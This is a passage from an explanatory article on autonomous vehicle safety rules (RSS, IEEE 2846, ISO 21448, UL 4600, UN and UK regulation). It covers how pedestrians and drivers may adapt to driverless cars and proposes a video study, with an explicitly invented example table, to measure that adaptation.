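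Most of that distance comes from the choice to brake gently. If the car behind also braked at 8 m/s², 10 metres would be enough. The longer gap protects its passengers and whoever is following it.

When another driver merges, for example, 7.6 metres ahead, the typical gap in front of a Waymo, the AV is suddenly much closer than its safe distance. Under RSS the AV is not to blame, but it must restore the distance. If the merging car holds 15 m/s, the AV has to brake at 4 m/s² for about a second, to roughly 40 kilometres an hour, before the growing gap is long enough again. If the merging car is pulling away, the AV can brake less. Another RSS rule is that right of way is "given, not taken", so an AV may not insist on its priority against someone who ignores it, and anyone who knows the rule knows they can go first.

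IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions that developers of any safety model must make about other road users, including how hard the car in front might brake, how fast a pedestrian might move and how long people take to respond. It does not prescribe values for them.

How careful the car is depends on the assumptions its developer makes about how people move. Suppose a person hidden by a parked SUV is one metre from the car's path. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s they reach it in 0.7 seconds, and at a run of 3 m/s in 0.33 seconds, which is barely longer than the car's response time. A developer who assumes that hidden pedestrians walk will let the car pass the SUV faster than one who assumes that they run. If people around AVs stop pausing at the edge of a parked vehicle, the assumption that they walk gradually becomes wrong, although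 the software has not changed.

As people learn how AVs behave, assumptions about how close people merge or whether they look before stepping out can become wrong, while physical limits, such as how hard a car can brake, stay the same. If people leave smaller margins after the developer has fixed these assumptions, the formula still gives 26 metres, but more encounters begin inside that distance. Suppose the share that begins there rises from 2 to 3 percent, and each encounter is as dangerous as before. The risk from such encounters then rises by half, yet an audit against the formula would still find the car blameless. The AV would also brake hard more often, which affects the driver behind.

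Updating the assumptions can also make things worse, because an AV that keeps longer gaps attracts more cut-ins. A car that slowed earlier for everyone at the kerb could likewise encourage more pedestrians to step out. Someone has to decide how much of this boldness the car should accommodate, because neither RSS nor IEEE 2846 specifies it.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short, as when software misreads a scene. It requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. Misuse here mainly means misuse by the person in the vehicle, such as sleeping when they should be supervising the system. A pedestrian who steps out because the car will stop is not using the product, so a manufacturer could read the requirement as excluding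 this behaviour. However, the standard also aims more broadly to find unknown dangerous situations and make them rarer, and this covers situations that become common because people have adapted to the cars.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, suits the problem better. Koopman did much of the work on the first edition, published in 2020, and the third appeared in 2023. Under the standard, developers should address misuse and the behaviour of people outside the vehicle. They must also use safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to specific claims in the safety case. A developer might claim, for example, that fewer than one pedestrian in 200 steps out less than two seconds ahead of the car. If the measured share is higher, the claim is false, and the developer has to revise the argument or the car. An indicator like this would detect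 adaptation if the developer chose to include it.

Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them. The UN has been working on binding rules for automated driving systems in general, not just lane keeping. Its working party on automated vehicles completed a draft in January 2026 for its parent body to vote on that June. UN vehicle regulations usually take at least half a year to enter into force after a vote, so the new rules did not yet bind manufacturers in late 2026. The draft calls for a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. Reports of crashes and dangerous events involving the vehicles would reveal some of the ways people adapt to them, but not what happens between two people after the AV has gone.

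Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than it would otherwise have been. The second aim covers crashes that don't involve an AV, so a rise in collisions between cyclists and human drivers would count against the policy. The Act also requires the government to monitor how the vehicles perform and to report every year. In 2026 the government asked the public for its views on self-driving vehicle safety, and it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. It is still an open question how the government would detect a change in the behaviour of people who never come into contact with an AV.

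### A test for adaptation

Researchers could measure such a change directly by filming the same junctions in a district before AVs arrive and for several years afterwards, and doing the same in a similar district without AVs. At each encounter they would record the gap, whether the person took it, and what kind of vehicle was coming. This would include refused gaps, which the study of cut-ins in front of Waymos lacked. They would also count near misses, for instance encounters in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, and divide them by the number of encounters, because a rate per mile would rise merely because a street had become busier.

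The table uses invented figures for the average gap that pedestrians accept in front of human-driven cars.

| | Before AVs | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with AVs | 4.0 s | 3.7 s | −0.3 s |
| District without AVs | 4.1 s | 4.0 s | −0.1 s |

Pedestrians became a little bolder in both places, perhaps because of a change in the law or the weather. The extra 0.2 seconds in the first district is a sign of carry-over. If pedestrians there accepted gaps of 3.4 seconds in front of AVs, the further 0.3 seconds would suggest recalibration or exploitation. Interviews at the kerb could help distinguish the two.

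The necessary samples are large but within reach of automatic video analysis. If accepted gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, detecting a difference of 0.2 seconds takes roughly 1,800 crossings for each of the four figures in the table. If one encounter in 200 is a near miss, detecting a 25% rise in near misses takes about 100,000 encounters for each figure. These are minimums, because people at the same junction influence one another and a new school or bus stop can change behaviour across a whole district. Several pairs of districts would therefore be much better than one. The districts in a pair should not be neighbours, because people who learn habits around AVs keep them when they cross the boundary.

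AV companies could supply part of the data. Their cars already record the people around them, and before a launch they usually drive the same streets for months with a human driver. Published counts of how often a car had to brake hard for someone, per encounter and per month, would show whether the people around it were changing their behaviour. The companies have little reason to publish these counts voluntarily, and Arizona's attempt to make them report near misses failed.

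Researchers can film how people cross the road among only human drivers until driverless cars arrive. In Phoenix and San Francisco, they can now only look for old traffic footage. They can still film in London and Munich, where Waymo plans to start.
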